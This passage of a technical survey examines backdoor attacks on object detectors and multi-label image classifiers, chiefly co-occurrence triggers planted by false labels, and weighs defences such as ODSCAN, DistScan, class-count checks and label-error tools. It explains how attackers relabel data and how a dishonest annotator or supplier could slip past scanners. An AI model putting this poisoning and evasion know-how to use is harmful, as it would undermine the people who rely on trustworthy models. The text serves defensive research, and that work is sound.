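No other group appears to have repeated the co-occurrence experiment. Cheng and colleagues' published code can poison pictures only with stamped patches, so anyone repeating the experiment would first have to write the relabelling step.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared ODSCAN with their own scanner, DistScan, on attacks in which one trigger disrupts the detection of objects across the whole scene. They report that ODSCAN fails against these attacks. The trigger can be anywhere in the picture, and the attack has no fixed pair of victim and target classes, so ODSCAN's shortlist doesn't help. In Cheng and colleagues' own BadDet test, however, ODSCAN handled a patch that changed the class of every object.

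The co-occurrence backdoors in Cheng and colleagues' experiment suited the scanner better because each had a fixed target class. An attacker could avoid having a fixed target by relabelling the victim as a different class in each training picture. That might make the backdoor harder to find, but it would probably also make it less reliable.

### What a recovered trigger proves

A patch that passes ODSCAN's final test shows that the detector has a serious weakness, but not that somebody planted it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no defence can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about one or the other.

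They give two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels. The resulting classifier tended to label pictures of other things "cat" when they added a hat. Every training label was correct and the hats looked fairly realistic, so it is unclear why an algorithm should treat a hat as more suspicious than any other feature of the pictures. In the second, they didn't change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball".

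A co-occurrence trigger is even more natural than a pasted hat because the objects really were in the scene. Some of the labels are false, but a defender who has only the finished model cannot check them.

Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences all rely on some assumption. ODSCAN assumes that a planted trigger is a small patch near its victim and works more often, and with higher confidence, than natural patches. The backdoors with two signs fitted this assumption well.

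Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is anything that a picture either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average output on pictures with the feature, after training on exactly k other pictures that have it. The output here is a score for how clearly the model prefers a picture's training label to the alternatives. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

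s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the average score is 1.50 after training on 100 such pictures and 1.53 after 101, the strength at k = 100 is 0.03. To estimate these values for a simple backdoor, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, changed their labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They argue that if some other feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one instead.

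The presence of a person, a car and a traffic light together is also a feature in this sense. Nobody has measured whether it is the strongest one in COCO, but it may well not be, because correctly labelled scenes with only some of the three objects counteract the false labels.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models that nobody had attacked, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image produced the same wrong answer for 93.8% of the 50,000 test images.

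The paper also searched for natural counterparts of the composite attack by letting the pattern replace half of the picture. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, such patterns succeeded 99.95% of the time on average, compared with 88.3% for small patches. This isn't surprising, since half of the original object is gone, but it means a high success rate for such a large pattern is not evidence of a planted backdoor. Retraining one model to resist small patches reduced their success rate from 95% to 27%, but the half-picture patterns still worked every time.

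These figures come from classifiers that give each picture one label, so they don't carry over directly to object detectors. But they suggest a risk in searching for triggers as large as a car, because clean detectors might have equally effective patterns of that size. The strongest evidence that ODSCAN found planted backdoors is therefore that no patch met both the success and confidence thresholds on the clean detectors.

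Reese and colleagues found a clearer gap between planted and natural triggers in a TrojAI round with traffic-sign classifiers. They optimised small patches, covering 5 to 15% of a sign, on both clean and backdoored models. Some patches on the backdoored models succeeded more than 80% of the time. Where the attacker had planted a trigger for the sign's class, 73% of these patches produced the same false class as that trigger. Most also looked like the planted trigger. But one patch reproduced the effect of a colour filter, so a scanner can find what a backdoor does without recovering the trigger the attacker used.

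Excluding the patches that had recovered planted triggers, success rates were similar on clean and backdoored models. The remaining small patches on signs succeeded at most 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Co-occurrence backdoors may not always stand out this clearly. In Xu and colleagues' tests on multi-label classifiers, success rates varied widely between combinations, so the weaker backdoors could overlap in success rate with natural weaknesses.

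Reese and colleagues also describe how a trigger made of ordinary objects could arise without an attacker. A model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs may learn that a football pitch indicates a school, because many schools have one and few military bases do. It could then mistake a base with a pitch for a school, and an army could exploit this by building a pitch on its base. Whether the weakness was deliberate matters little to someone deciding whether to use the model, but they would need evidence from the training labels to accuse a supplier or an annotator of sabotage.

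## Checking class statistics in the labels and in the model's output

A company that hired the annotators can check the training labels before it trains a model. The false labels should show up in the class counts, because the attacker described by Chen and colleagues changes every annotation that contains all the trigger classes, while ordinary mistakes are spread over many combinations. Chen and colleagues argue that the false labels are hard to distinguish from common labelling mistakes, citing a Google dataset on emotions in which 30% of the entries are mislabelled. They are right about a single picture, since anyone can overlook a traffic light. The calculation below follows from the published algorithm, but nobody appears to have tested it as a defence.

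### Counting combinations of labels

The table uses the earlier invented example of 80,000 training pictures, 1,200 of which show a person, a car and a traffic light. Its other counts are also invented.

| Classes in the annotation | Expected pictures | After the disappearing attack | After the appearing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, car, traffic light | 1,200 | **0** | 1,200 |
| Person, traffic light | 2,000 | 800 | 2,000 |
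| Car, traffic light | 1,600 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Person, car | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Traffic light | 2,700 | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| Person, car, traffic light, truck | 300 | 0 | **1,200** |
| Truck | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,900 |

After the disappearing attack, no picture has all three trigger labels. After the appearing attack, all 1,200 trigger scenes have a truck label, up from a quarter. The totals for single classes also change, but less clearly, since a shortage of traffic lights might only mean that more of the pictures come from villages.

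A good source for the expected counts is a separate random sample of pictures, collected in the same way as the training set and labelled by someone with no connection to the first annotators. In a sample of 5,000, about 75 pictures would show all three objects, which scales up to 1,200 in 80,000. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026), which re-annotated well-known image collections, found that one person needed an average of 2.5 seconds to search a COCO picture for one class and mark what was there. At that speed, checking 5,000 pictures for 80 classes takes about 280 hours, which is affordable for a company but not cheap.

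A defender without a reference sample can estimate the expected count from the suspect labels themselves. After the disappearing attack, 1,500 pictures have a traffic-light label, of which 800 also have a person and 400 a car. If people and cars appeared independently in pictures with traffic lights, about 800 × 400 / 1,500 = 213 pictures would have both, but none do. The estimate is well below the true 1,200 because the attack has also reduced the counts used to calculate it, but a gap of 213 is still far too large to be due to chance. However, a gap can also occur without an attack, because many objects rarely appear together. People often appear with surfboards and often with ovens, but a collection may well have no picture of all three.

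### Rare combinations and false alarms

A reference sample avoids that problem but gives unreliable estimates for rare combinations. Most of the 82,160 possible combinations of three COCO classes are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of them each occur in one of every 80,000 pictures on average. About 6% of these will turn up in the reference sample by luck, and the defender will then expect 16 pictures of each in the training set. But each has a 37% chance of being absent from the training set. The defender would therefore find about 220 combinations with 16 expected pictures and none observed, even though no attacker had tampered with them.

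Ignoring every combination with fewer than ten reference pictures would remove almost all of these false alarms. The attacker gains little from this rule, because a rare trigger is also weak. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.35%, which Chen and colleagues used to compare triggers of different lengths, the reference sample would contain about 17 trigger scenes. The 20 pictures per class that ODSCAN needs would be too few for this check.

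An alarm is quick to follow up. In the example, 8,000 pictures have labels for a person and a car but not for a traffic light, but 1,200 of them (15%) do show one. Someone checking 200 of the 8,000 for traffic lights would find about 30 in less than ten minutes.

An attacker who knows about the check could leave some trigger scenes correctly labelled. If the attacker left half of them alone, the defender would count 600 instead of the expected 1,200. Chance variation in the reference sample has a standard deviation of about 140 on this scale, so the gap would still be obvious. The 600 correct labels would also work against the backdoor during training.

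Class counts are less useful when the trigger depends on where the objects are. In the attack by Zhao and colleagues on object detectors, the annotator deletes the box of a person under an umbrella but keeps the boxes of other people in the picture, so the number of pictures with both a person and an umbrella may hardly change. The defender would have to count arrangements of boxes to find that no umbrella has a person directly underneath. In the version that changes the person's class to stop sign, 1,779 pictures would have a stop sign under an umbrella, which is easier to spot. But there are many more possible arrangements than class combinations, so searching them all would produce more false alarms.

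### How many labels are wrong anyway

An attack on 1.5% of the pictures is also harder to notice when the labels already contain many errors. Penquitt and colleagues had crowd workers search the pictures in four datasets again, draw missing boxes and vote at least 11 times on the class of each object. On the 5,000 COCO validation pictures, the number of boxes rose from 36,781 to 51,487.

The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original boxes. Clear cases are objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had a probability of at least 80% based on the votes.

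| Collection | Missing boxes | Missing boxes, clear cases | Wrong class | Wrong class, clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (validation pictures) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

The highest figures partly reflect different labelling rules. Some regions in KITTI are deliberately left unlabelled, and a single box in COCO sometimes covers a whole group. Experts who checked 600 of the COCO pictures put the share of missing objects at 13.1% and the share of wrong classes at 3.9%, the latter with a margin of 2.5 points. The rate of missing objects therefore depends heavily on what counts as an object.

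COCO's training pictures have the same problem. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) describes a revised training set with 1.09 million object outlines, up from 860,000 in the original. Many of the added outlines came from another dataset and from models trained on it, and people corrected labels by hand only in the validation set, so some of the added outlines may be wrong.

An attack that deletes boxes could easily go unnoticed in the totals. At a rate of 1.5%, it would affect 75 of COCO's 5,000 validation pictures. If each has three traffic lights, the attacker would delete 225 boxes, while the labels already have 2,685 clear cases of a missing box. Changing the class of one car in each of the 75 pictures would be more conspicuous, because COCO has only 98 clear cases of a wrong class and the attack would increase that number by 77%.

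For a multi-label classifier, ordinary annotations are probably more complete than the table suggests. If an annotator marks nine of the ten cars in a street, the picture is still labeled "car". The label is wrongly missing only if the annotator misses every car. Such mistakes should occur mostly in pictures where the object is small or half hidden, whereas the attacker also removes the "traffic light" label from pictures with a large traffic light in plain view.

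Ordinary errors also have little effect on the combination check. If annotators miss the traffic light in 10% of pictures, regardless of what else they show, the count for person, car and traffic light falls from 1,200 to 1,080, not to zero. So a 1.5% attack is small compared with COCO's overall error rate but very large for the one combination it affects.

### Tools that look for wrong boxes

Several tools search annotations for errors one box at a time. They run a detector on the pictures and compare its boxes with the annotated ones. They differ in how they rank the disagreements:

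- ObjectLab gives each picture a score for overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and swapped classes.
- MetaDetect trains a second model to estimate whether a predicted box with no matching annotation is correct.
- Loss inspection looks for boxes where the annotation causes a two-stage detector a large training error.

Penquitt and colleagues tested all three on the real errors they had found. They also tried simply sorting the unmatched boxes by the detector's confidence. Precision is the share of flagged boxes that were real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the tool flagged. These are the results for COCO, at the setting that gave each method the best balance of the two:

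| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Review every unmatched box | 2.1% | 98.3% |
| Sort by confidence | 37.9% | 51.1% |
| ObjectLab | 34.5% | 27.9% |
| MetaDetect | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Loss inspection | 13.9% | 31.1% |

Sorting by confidence gave the best balance on all four collections. Loss inspection had to use a different detector from the other methods, which may explain part of its low score. The earlier *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) had similar results on KITTI. It found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best tools missed up to 66% of these errors.

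Deleted traffic lights could be easier to find than these real errors, many of which involve tiny or ambiguous objects. Tools tend to do better on artificial errors than on real ones, and a deliberately deleted label is more like an artificial one. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a tool that trains on errors it creates by removing boxes, changing their classes and adding boxes where there is no object. A backdoor attacker makes the same three changes. The tool found real errors in COCO and VOC, but the paper's examples also include false alarms.

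Even a recall of 50% would be enough to expose the attack if the defender grouped the findings by the other labels in each picture. The defender would then see that traffic light labels are missing from every scene with a person and a car but only occasionally elsewhere. In an ungrouped list, the 600 or so missing traffic lights would be hard to notice among hundreds of thousands of other findings. None of these studies looked for deliberate errors, so this too is untested.

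### A checker that learned from the false labels

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes backdoors with false labels as naturally vulnerable to defences that compare labels with pictures. The methods it recommends include confident learning, which uses a model's confidence in each label to decide which labels a person should inspect. Low confidence suggests that the label is wrong.

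Checking labels against a model's predictions can fail if the model learned from the same labels. Xu and colleagues tried CleanLab, a widely used tool for confident learning, on their own label-only attack. The model was about as confident in the false labels as in the correct ones, and sometimes more confident. Random errors get low confidence because the model finds no pattern in them, but a backdoor is a pattern the model can learn. They also tried five training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, but the attack success rate remained at 100% on CIFAR-10 and between 78% and 94% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

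Those tests used one label per picture and a trigger chosen to be easy to learn, so they may overstate the problem for street scenes. But the same mechanism applies. A model trained on the relabelled street scenes will tend to be confident that a picture with a person and a car has no traffic light, so CleanLab would flag nothing.

The defender therefore needs a checker that hasn't learned from the suspect labels. Dey and Islam's search for false labels worked far better with features from a public network than with features from the poisoned model. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text. CLIP sorts the training inputs into probably clean and probably poisoned ones, then guides the retraining of the backdoored model. The paper reports attack success rates below 1% across 11 types of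 attack and four datasets, with accuracy falling by at most 0.3 points. It lists clean-image backdoors among its targets.

For missing objects, the closest equivalent is Grounding DINO, the detector that Penquitt and colleagues used for most of their tests. It finds objects from a text description, so a defender can use it to find traffic lights without training it on the suspect annotations. A public model may already have learned from COCO's original labels, since the dataset is so widely used, but those labels would not contain the attacker's changes.

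### Repairing the classifier instead of the labels

Lee and colleagues instead repair the trained model. Their defence relies on a difference in how the weights of clean and backdoored models converge during training. The defender resets part of the weights and fine-tunes the model, and also uses a few rounds of knowledge distillation to preserve its ordinary accuracy. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The method needs no additional clean pictures, a practical advantage over the fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues tried, which used 5,000.

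The paper's abstract describes the defence as effective on two benchmark datasets but gives no attack success rates or mAP. When a student learns from a model with a patch backdoor, the clean pictures contain no patch, so the teacher never produces the wrong output for the student to copy. Ordinary street scenes, however, do contain co-occurrence triggers. If the backdoored model serves as the teacher, it will leave the traffic light out of its predictions for those scenes, and the student may learn to do the same. Distillation could therefore restore some of what the reset removed, unless the defender excludes such scenes or limits how closely the student follows the teacher.

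### DistScan: comparing a detector's boxes with its training classes

A company that downloads a trained detector may never see the labels. DistScan, Wang and colleagues' scanner, needs only the number of annotated objects per class in the training set, some clean images, and the detector's candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression. Unlike trigger inversion, it doesn't search for a trigger pattern or use the model's weights.

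The idea is that a detector picks up the class frequencies of its training data. If 60% of the annotated objects are people, roughly 60% of its candidate boxes should be too. Wang and colleagues found that planting a backdoor shifts these shares, even on pictures without the trigger. DistScan measures the shift in four steps:

1. Run the detector on the clean pictures and collect all its candidate boxes.
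2. Drop the boxes with a confidence below 0.0005.
3. Count the remaining boxes in each class and convert the counts to shares.
4. Compare these with the shares in the training labels, and flag the detector if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If pᵢ is the share of class i in the training labels, qᵢ its share among the boxes, and mᵢ the average of the two, the divergence is

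½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is zero when the shares are identical. Here is an example with three classes and invented shares:

| | Person | Car | Traffic light | Divergence from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Boxes from a clean detector | 58% | 31% | 11% | 0.0002 |
| Boxes from a backdoored detector | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.022 |

Wang and colleagues use whole photographs for the one-stage detector YOLOv5, but for Faster R-CNN they cut out single objects, ten for each class, because its second stage learns from separate regions rather than whole scenes. When they used whole photographs instead, DistScan's accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO fell from 95% to 69%.

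The confidence limit matters just as much. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, accuracy was 95% with a limit of 0.0005 and 68% with a limit of 0.001. With no limit it was 50%, the same as guessing, because this detector starts with an equal number of boxes for every class. The method is so sensitive to this setting that it may need new tuning for each kind of detector.

### Results on 288 detectors

Wang and colleagues trained 288 detectors on VOC and COCO. A quarter of the detectors were clean, and each of the others had one of three backdoors that affect the whole scene when the trigger appears. One gives every object the same wrong class, one makes all objects disappear, and one fills the picture with false detections.

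DistScan classified an average of 97% of the models correctly. Its lowest accuracy across the 12 combinations of attack, dataset and detector was 91.7%. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50%. The third method, MIA, looks for disagreement between the two stages of Faster R-CNN, so it can't scan YOLOv5. Its accuracy on Faster R-CNN averaged 69%, compared with 96% for DistScan.

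The test favours DistScan in two ways. First, the researchers set each method's threshold to the value that worked best on the models under test, which a defender with a single unknown detector can't do. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was still between 0.91 and 1.00. Second, the researchers kept only backdoors that reduced the mAP below 0.05 on triggered pictures, and these probably shift the class shares more than an attack on one class would.

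ODSCAN was at a disadvantage because there was no fixed pair of victim and target classes. Wang and colleagues also point out that it searches for a patch of a single colour, while some of their triggers were patterns such as a chessboard. Raising the number of search steps from 30 to 100 didn't help.

A further test with 360 models is more relevant to a backdoor with a narrow target. It added two more detector designs, YOLOv8 and DETR, and three of the BadDet attacks, which invent an object, change an object's class or hide objects. DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87, clearly lower than in the main test but still above MIA's 0.73 and ODSCAN's 0.58. As expected, detectors with a backdoor that invents objects or changes their class produced more boxes of the target class on clean pictures, and those with a backdoor that hides a class produced fewer boxes of it.

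All of these backdoors used an added pattern as the trigger. Wang and colleagues did not test co-occurrence triggers or attacks that change only labels.

### False labels in the reference

A label-only attack raises a problem that a patch attack by a model supplier need not, because the false labels can also change the reference that DistScan uses. Suppose a training set has 6,000 people, 3,000 cars and 1,000 traffic lights, and the attacker deletes 400 of the lights. The labels now suggest that 6.3% of the objects are traffic lights instead of 10%. A detector trained on them will tend to produce fewer traffic-light boxes, in line with the false labels:

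| | Person | Car | Traffic light | Divergence from the detector's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes from the backdoored detector | 62% | 32% | 6% | – |
| False training labels | 62.5% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 0.00004 |
| Correct labels | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.0028 |

The backdoored detector looks even more normal than the clean one in the earlier example when its output is compared with the false labels, but the divergence is about 70 times larger when its output is compared with the correct labels. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the difference follows from DistScan's premise that a detector reproduces the class frequencies of the labels it learned from.

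The correct class frequencies would have to come from someone other than the attacker. A customer who hired a dishonest annotator could estimate them from an independently labelled sample. But a customer who downloads a model usually relies on counts published by its supplier, and a dishonest supplier can publish counts that match the detector's output.

Even with the correct frequencies, the shift might be too small to notice. The example has only three classes, but with 80 classes, traffic lights might make up 1.5% of the objects, and halving that share would produce a divergence of about 0.0006. It is an open question whether this exceeds the normal variation between clean detectors.

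The clean pictures could affect the result, because a co-occurrence backdoor is active in some of them. About 12 of 800 random COCO photographs would show a person, a car and a traffic light, and the missing lights in those would add slightly to the shift. This effect disappears with Faster R-CNN, because a cut-out picture of one object can't contain the whole trigger. DistScan would then have to detect the backdoor from its effect on traffic lights seen alone, an effect that the correctly labelled training pictures counteract.

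### Counting combinations in the output

DistScan adds up the boxes of each class over all pictures, so it loses the information about which classes appeared together. A defender with correctly labelled pictures could keep that information and apply the combination check to the model's output. For each combination of classes in the correct labels, they would count how often the model reports all of them.

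Chen and colleagues' trigger would appear in about 75 of 5,000 COCO pictures. Their clean ML-Decoder model missed the traffic light in 9.6% of such scenes, so it would report the light in about 68 of the 75. Their backdoored model would report it in only about seven. The loss of about 60 correct answers is hard to see in an average over 80 classes but obvious in a table broken down by object combination.

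This check would work for multi-label classifiers as well as detectors. False training labels couldn't distort it, because it compares the model's output with the correct labels of the test pictures. It would still raise some false alarms, since clean models also do badly on certain combinations of objects, for example where one of them is usually far away. Running a second model from an unrelated supplier on the same pictures would help identify these cases. If both models miss the traffic lights, the scenes are probably difficult, but if only one does, its training labels are worth checking.
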